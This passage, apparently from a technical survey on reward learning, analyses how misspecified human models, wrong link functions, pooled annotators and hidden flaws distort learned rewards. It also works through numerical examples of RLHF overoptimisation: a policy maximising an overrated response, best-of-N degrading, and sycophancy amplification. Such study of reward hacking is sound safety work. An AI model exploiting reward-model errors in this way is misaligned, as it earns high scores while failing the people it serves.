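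When the algorithm assumed Boltzmann rationality but the person had another bias, its log loss could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether, because it became confident in the wrong reward. In one grid, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because she doesn't see the larger one further away. The algorithm infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

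An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of an algorithm that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness.

Log loss may make misspecification look more harmful than it is. It treats (4, 2, 0) as wrong when the true reward is (2, 1, 0), though both rewards rank all policies in the same order. So these experiments show that wrong models of human behaviour can make an algorithm confidently wrong about the exact reward, but they don't measure how much true reward a machine would lose by acting on the inferred reward.

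### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, do measure this loss. They planned optimally with the learned reward and recorded the true reward this earned as a percentage of the maximum. The environments were random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares.

They compared fixed models of the demonstrator with two ways of training a neural network to model how the demonstrator plans. The first used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to learn the bias, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The second had no known rewards, so it started from a network trained to plan optimally and adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. The last column shows results with the network replaced by an exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour.

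| Simulated demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, start from optimal | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Hyperbolic, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
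| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the demonstrator's bias worked better than assuming a fixed one. But when the demonstrator was optimal, the network's imprecise planning lowered performance by about 10 points compared with the exact planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, at least with the networks they had.

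The exact planner also did well with several biased demonstrators. It earned 96.1% of the available reward when it learned from a hyperbolic discounter, but only 8.7% when it learned from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. In these grids, a machine can earn nearly all the reward by finding the best square and staying there. Shah and colleagues point out that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches that square still reveals where it is. The random mistakes of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator do more damage because an algorithm that assumes near-optimal behaviour treats them as deliberate.

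Their most instructive result came from leaving out the optimal starting point and training the network and the rewards together from scratch. This method predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids with 72% accuracy, the best of all the methods, but the learned rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Choosing the method with the best predictions would therefore have produced a nearly worthless reward. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem, in which a wrong planner and a wrong reward together predict behaviour well.

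### More recent models

Recent work continues to build richer models of people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) follows Shah and colleagues in learning the link between behaviour and reward from data. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer biases in people's attention, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets a person's foresight vary with the state. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who are still learning, without assuming that they are noisily optimal or always take the action that currently looks best.

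These approaches aim to bring the assumed model closer to the real one, but leave open how close it has to be. *Supervised Reward Inference* summarises Skalse and Abate as showing that a wrong model almost always produces a wrong reward. This fairly describes their results for ORD, but Shah and colleagues' exact planner had the wrong model of a hyperbolic discounter and still earned 96%.

### Measurements that would connect experiments and theorems

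A worst-case theorem shows that some combination of reward and bias causes a failure, but not how common such combinations are. An experiment estimates how common failures are among the cases it samples, but it can easily miss rare disasters. In the study by Freedman and colleagues, a few more or fewer extreme trials would have completely changed the average but left the median at zero.

Existing experiments are also hard to compare with the theorems because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error but report the reward error as a Euclidean distance. Shah and colleagues report something close to regret but don't measure how far each assumed model is from the demonstrator. A more informative experiment would plot both the STARC distance and the regret against the measured model error. It would also report how strong the demonstrator's preferences are relative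 to the noise, because weak preferences turned a small model error into a reversed reward in the earlier table.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) comes close to this design, though it learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Its experiment sets the error in beliefs about hidden states to chosen levels and measures the resulting error in the reward. Larger belief errors generally led to larger reward errors, and collecting more comparisons didn't remove the effect.

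Theory can also predict the shape of such a plot for some errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if an expert's β is wrong by some fraction, the expert's loss, measured by the learner's objective, is at most a constant times the square of that fraction. The bound for a 10% error is therefore a hundredth of the bound for a 100% error.

Experimenters should also vary the kind of model error while keeping its size fixed, and search for the worst kind. In small grids, they could find the worst case exactly and compare it with the average over random errors. If the two were close for realistic rewards, the worst-case theorems would matter much less in practice. For human data, experimenters could assign participants a reward by paying them for their score, as long as the payment outweighs whatever else participants want from the game.

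## Do the guarantees hold for reward models trained on human comparisons?

The results so far mostly concern rewards inferred from demonstrations. Developers of language models usually rely on comparisons instead. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward. Skalse and Abate intend their tools to cover other kinds of reward learning too, and the definitions of robustness apply to comparisons without change.

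### Comparisons in the same framework

Let G(ζ) be the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory ζ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of comparisons, a person prefers ζ₁ to ζ₂ with probability

σ(β(G(ζ₁) − G(ζ₂))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

For a language model, the trajectory is a whole response, and G is the single number that the reward model gives it. The behavioural model f takes a reward function and returns, for every pair of responses, the probability p that one is chosen over the other. The log-odds of that choice, log(p/(1 − p)), equal β times the difference in return between the two responses. With unlimited data, comparisons therefore determine the difference in return for every pair.

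Comparisons reveal more about the reward than a policy does. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible pieces of trajectories, including single transitions, determine the reward of every transition that can happen. If people compare only complete trajectories from the starting states, the only potential shaping the data can't rule out uses a Φ that has the same value in every starting state.

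The noise in people's choices again provides information. If people never made mistakes, we could learn that they prefer A to B and B to C, but not whether they prefer B to an even chance of A or C. Skalse and colleagues warn that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Comparisons also expose the hidden bets described earlier, because people who see both outcomes of a bet will strongly prefer winning to losing. The transition function doesn't appear in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a mistake about it can't distort the learned reward.

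As with Boltzmann-rational agents, a wrong temperature only rescales the learned reward, because it multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor. The main tool for partitions shows that the model tolerates only errors equivalent to applying the Bradley–Terry formula to another reward with the same ordering of policies. In a deterministic environment with one starting state, a wrong temperature is the only such error that changes the data. In a stochastic environment, the model also tolerates people who give too much credit for good luck and too much blame for bad luck, as long as the two cancel on average for each action.

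### A wrong link function

The function that turns a difference in return into a probability is called the link. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function σ. Suppose people instead choose the better option with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the difference in return. If A, B and C have returns 2, 1 and 0, people prefer A to B 84.1% of the time, B to C 84.1%, and A to C 97.7%. The corresponding log-odds are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76.

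Under Bradley–Terry, the third number would have to be the sum of the first two, 3.34. No reward fits these data, so the condition on impossible data fails and the model is not robust to this error under either definition. Any increasing link other than the logistic fails in the same way. A reward fits only if the log-odds L satisfies L(x + y) = L(x) + L(y) for all differences x and y, and the only increasing functions that do so are multiples of x, which give the logistic link again.

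When no reward fits, a practical algorithm still returns the reward that makes people's choices most probable. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this reward minimises the average KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

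The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs people compared. If they compared only A with B and A with C, the best fit is (2, 1.11, 0) up to scale. If they compared only A with C and B with C, it is (2, 0.89, 0) up to scale. Under the true reward, B is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. B is better than that gamble under the first learned reward and worse under the second. Both errors are small, with a STARC distance of about 0.03 from the true reward.

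The learned reward can even rank the wrong response first. Suppose A, B, C and D have returns 2, 1.9, 1 and 0, and people compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. The learned reward puts A above D by 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.34 but B above D by 3.52, so it ranks B above A. A Bradley–Terry reward fits these three comparisons perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the fit.

This reversal can't happen if every pair appears equally often. The best-fitting reward then predicts the right total number of wins for each response, so it ranks responses by total wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. A better response wins more often under any increasing link, so this ranking is correct for individual responses, but the reward can still misorder policies that mix them.

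Pukdee and colleagues also describe a case where a Bradley–Terry reward always fits. In this case, for each prompt, the preferred responses come from one distribution and the rejected responses come independently from another. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. Developers can arrange this by using separate generators for good and bad responses. If someone wrote each preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and a Bradley–Terry reward may not fit. Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the reward is right. If people favour long answers for no good reason, the reward will be higher for long answers too.

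In a test on synthetic data, Pukdee and colleagues altered Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward could fit them exactly but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was about as close to this best fit as one learned from the unaltered preferences. Its predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered preferences. The test confirms that training converges to the best fit, but by design it can't show how poorly that fit might describe what people want.

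### Preferences that no reward describes

People may judge different pairs by different standards. Suppose someone picks the more accurate answer when she notices a difference in accuracy, and otherwise picks the shorter one. Answer A is slightly more accurate and longer than B, which is slightly more accurate and longer than C. If she notices the difference in accuracy only between A and C, she prefers C to B, B to A, and A to C. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that no reward function can represent such a cycle. It proves guarantees for learning when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but they include extra terms for the part of the preferences that the model can't capture.

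*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is misleading. Three of the four responses, a, b, c and d, form a cycle: people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. A statistic based on the log-odds of comparisons between {a, b} and {c, d} favours {a, b}, but the best-fitting reward gives {a, b} the lower average. The example proves that such a reversal is possible, but it isn't evidence of how often real annotators cause one.

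### A perfect fit to the wrong reward

Annotators also differ from one another, and most reward models pool their answers. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes the population's average utility as the true reward and shows that pooling can reverse the ranking of two options. In a version of its example, 70% of people value an option at 1 and the rest value it at −10, while everyone values the alternative at 0. The option's average value is −2.3. But comparisons record only which option people choose, not how much they prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who value the option at 1 choose it with probability 0.731 and the rest almost never do, so it wins 0.7 × 0.731 ≈ 51% of comparisons. The fitted model therefore gives it a reward of about +0.05, relative to 0 for the alternative. Lowering the minority's value from −10 to −1,000,000 barely changes this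 reward.

Aouad and colleagues trace the bias to how the fit weights people. When the difference between the two responses' features is normally distributed, each person's weight is the average variance of her choices. Someone with strong preferences chooses predictably, so her choices have little variance and she counts for less. In the earlier example of Ann and Bob, by contrast, the algorithm learned a separate reward for each, and the more consistent person counted for too much. Whether −2.3 is the right target is also an ethical question, since someone who favours majority rule would accept the pooled answer.

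Their remedy, the sign estimator, picks a reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how large the differences in reward are. Aouad and colleagues prove that it ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from that average are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who overrates an option, someone else underrates it by the same amount. Under this assumption, the majority prefers whichever option has the higher average utility. For utilities that are linear in known features, the estimator's error shrinks like n^(−1/3) with n comparisons. The symmetry assumption fails in the 70/30 example, where a majority chooses the worse option and the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the standard fit.

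They also tested the method on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. Compared with the standard method, it reduced the angle between the learned and true utility vectors from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. The angle makes the standard method look worse than the disagreement rate does. If the differences between responses pointed equally in all directions, an angle of 63° would mean 35% disagreement, rather than the 12% observed.

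Using only the sign also helps when the link is unknown. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports experiments in which the true link was linear and the other algorithms assumed a logistic one. Most of those algorithms did much worse than with the right link, while the sign-based method did about as well. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) does not assume that the link is known. It also describes a "doubly robust" method by Xu and colleagues that converges to the right answer if either the model of people's preferences or the model of the reference policy is correct.

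These guarantees don't help when annotators can't see something that affects the reward. Suppose two answers look equally good, but one contains an undetectable error that lowers its true reward by 1. Annotators choose as though the error didn't exist, so a Bradley–Terry model whose reward omits the penalty fits their choices perfectly. In the framework's terms, g = f∘t, where t removes the penalty from the reward. Removing it can change the ordering of policies, so the Bradley–Terry model is not ORD-robust to g, however many comparisons we collect.

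### Small error on average

Work on RLHF often uses a third kind of guarantee. Earlier we bounded the error for every reward, or for every likely reward. Here the probability concerns the training data: with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the learned reward has a small average squared error on the training distribution D,

E_D[(R_H − R\*)²] ≤ ε².

This assumes that we have first matched the scale and constants that comparisons leave undetermined. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) argues that low training error does not guarantee low regret. A small example shows how a reward model can have low training error and still lead to high regret.

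| Response | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Acceptable | 49.99% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bad | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The learned reward is correct except on the bad response, where the error is 1. The average squared error is therefore 0.0001, so ε = 0.01. The learned reward misorders only about 0.02% of pairs drawn from the training distribution. Yet a machine that maximises it always gives the bad response and loses the whole achievable range. There is also a 37% chance that 10,000 sampled responses don't include the bad one, in which case the data wouldn't show the error.

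Whether a small average error is enough depends on how well the training data cover the policy we end up with. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, measure this with a coverage coefficient. With a single prompt, it is

C(π) = √( Σ_y π(y)² / D(y) ),

which is large if π often gives responses that are rare in the training data. They prove that

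|J_H(π) − J\*(π)| ≤ C(π) ε.

The proof rewrites the average error under π as an average over the training data, with each response weighted by π(y)/D(y), and then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a machine that always gives the bad response, C = √(1/0.0001) = 100, so the bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which equals the true error.

We can turn this into a bound on regret by splitting the loss as in the proof that STARC distances are sound. If π\* is optimal for the true reward and π_H for the learned one, the regret is at most

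(C(π\*) + C(π_H)) ε.

If every response makes up at least a share p of the training data, the regret is at most 2ε/√p. For a fixed training distribution that covers every response, a small enough error therefore guarantees a small regret. In the example, if all the error is on the bad response, the good response scores higher once ε falls below 0.008. But for any fixed ε, a response with a share of ε² or less can have an error of 1. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, and for any realistic ε, nearly all of them have a share below ε².

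Tang and colleagues add that we usually can't observe this average error from comparisons, because it depends on the true reward. More data also won't remove the part caused by a wrong link function, a pooled population or a hidden flaw.

### Staying close to the reference policy

Developers usually limit the damage by keeping the trained model close to a reference policy, often the language model as it was before this stage of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy as the most common method. The trained policy then maximises the learned reward minus λ times the divergence, and the solution is

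π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R_H(y)/λ).

The next table applies this formula to the example, with the training distribution as the reference policy.

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of the bad response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.01% | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | 14% | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 82% | 0.15 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0 |

Moderate optimisation raises the true reward, but a little more lowers it sharply. The learned reward rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't reveal the drop. The scale of the learned reward also matters now, because doubling it has the same effect as halving λ. With λ = 0.04 the true reward is 0.78, but if annotators are twice as consistent as the algorithm assumes, the learned reward doubles and the true reward drops to 0.15. A wrong temperature therefore preserves the ordering of policies but can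 still greatly reduce the true reward if nobody adjusts the penalty.

A KL penalty is weak against rare mistakes because it grows only with the logarithm of how rare a response is. The divergence of a policy that always gives the bad response is log(10,000) ≈ 9.2. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the χ²-divergence instead, which equals (C(π)² − 1)/2 when the training distribution is the reference policy. For the same policy it is about 5,000. The solution with this penalty is

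π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (R_H(y) − c)/λ),

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Their theory suggests a λ of about ε/C(π\*), which is 0.007 here. The policy then gives the bad response 0.3% of the time and earns 0.798, close to the maximum of 0.8.

This approach is a form of pessimism, which means distrusting a high predicted reward where little data support it. It removes C(π_H), the coverage of whatever policy the optimiser finds, from the bound on regret. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is then at most a constant times C(π\*)ε. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than a quarter of C(π\*)ε in general, when C(π\*) may be 4 or more. So even the best method needs training data that cover good responses well. They cite an earlier result that a KL penalty can fail to match this guarantee whatever its weight, though in the example above a well-chosen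 KL penalty does almost as well.

Best-of-N, another common method, draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the example, its true reward is about 0.80 with N = 10. With N = 10,000, the bad response appears in 63% of samples and is chosen whenever it appears, so the true reward drops to 0.29. In general, a larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain an overrated one. Huang and colleagues prove that, without stronger coverage assumptions, even the best choice of N can leave a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, which is worse than ε when ε is small.

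They also measured this on language models that solved school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. The accuracy of their pessimistic method levelled off instead of falling.

### Repairing the reward

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy but doesn't correct errors in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and argues for correcting the reward instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that support this approach. Policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while policies trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without it.

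Pessimism helps only with errors on responses that are rare in the data. In the 70/30 example, annotators could compare the two options a million times and the fitted reward model would still score the wrong one higher. No penalty based on coverage would correct this, because the data cover both options well.

For rare responses, developers can also collect more labels on those the optimiser is likely to produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret in terms of the remaining error on the newly labelled responses and a coverage factor, which can be unbounded. The error shrinks as labels accumulate, so the method selects responses for labelling that keep the coverage factor small. This requires an assumption about which rewards are plausible, because the coverage factor depends on the unknown true reward.

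Pukdee and colleagues propose a way to check coverage before training a reward model. Their measure, connectivity, is high if any two candidate rewards that differ on the test responses also differ on the pairs people compared. They trained simple reward models on the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Margin is the typical gap between the learned rewards of two responses.

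| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margin, which suggests that connectivity matters. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same source. The test labels came from another reward model, so the last column measures agreement with that model, which may share the biases of the people whose comparisons it was trained on.
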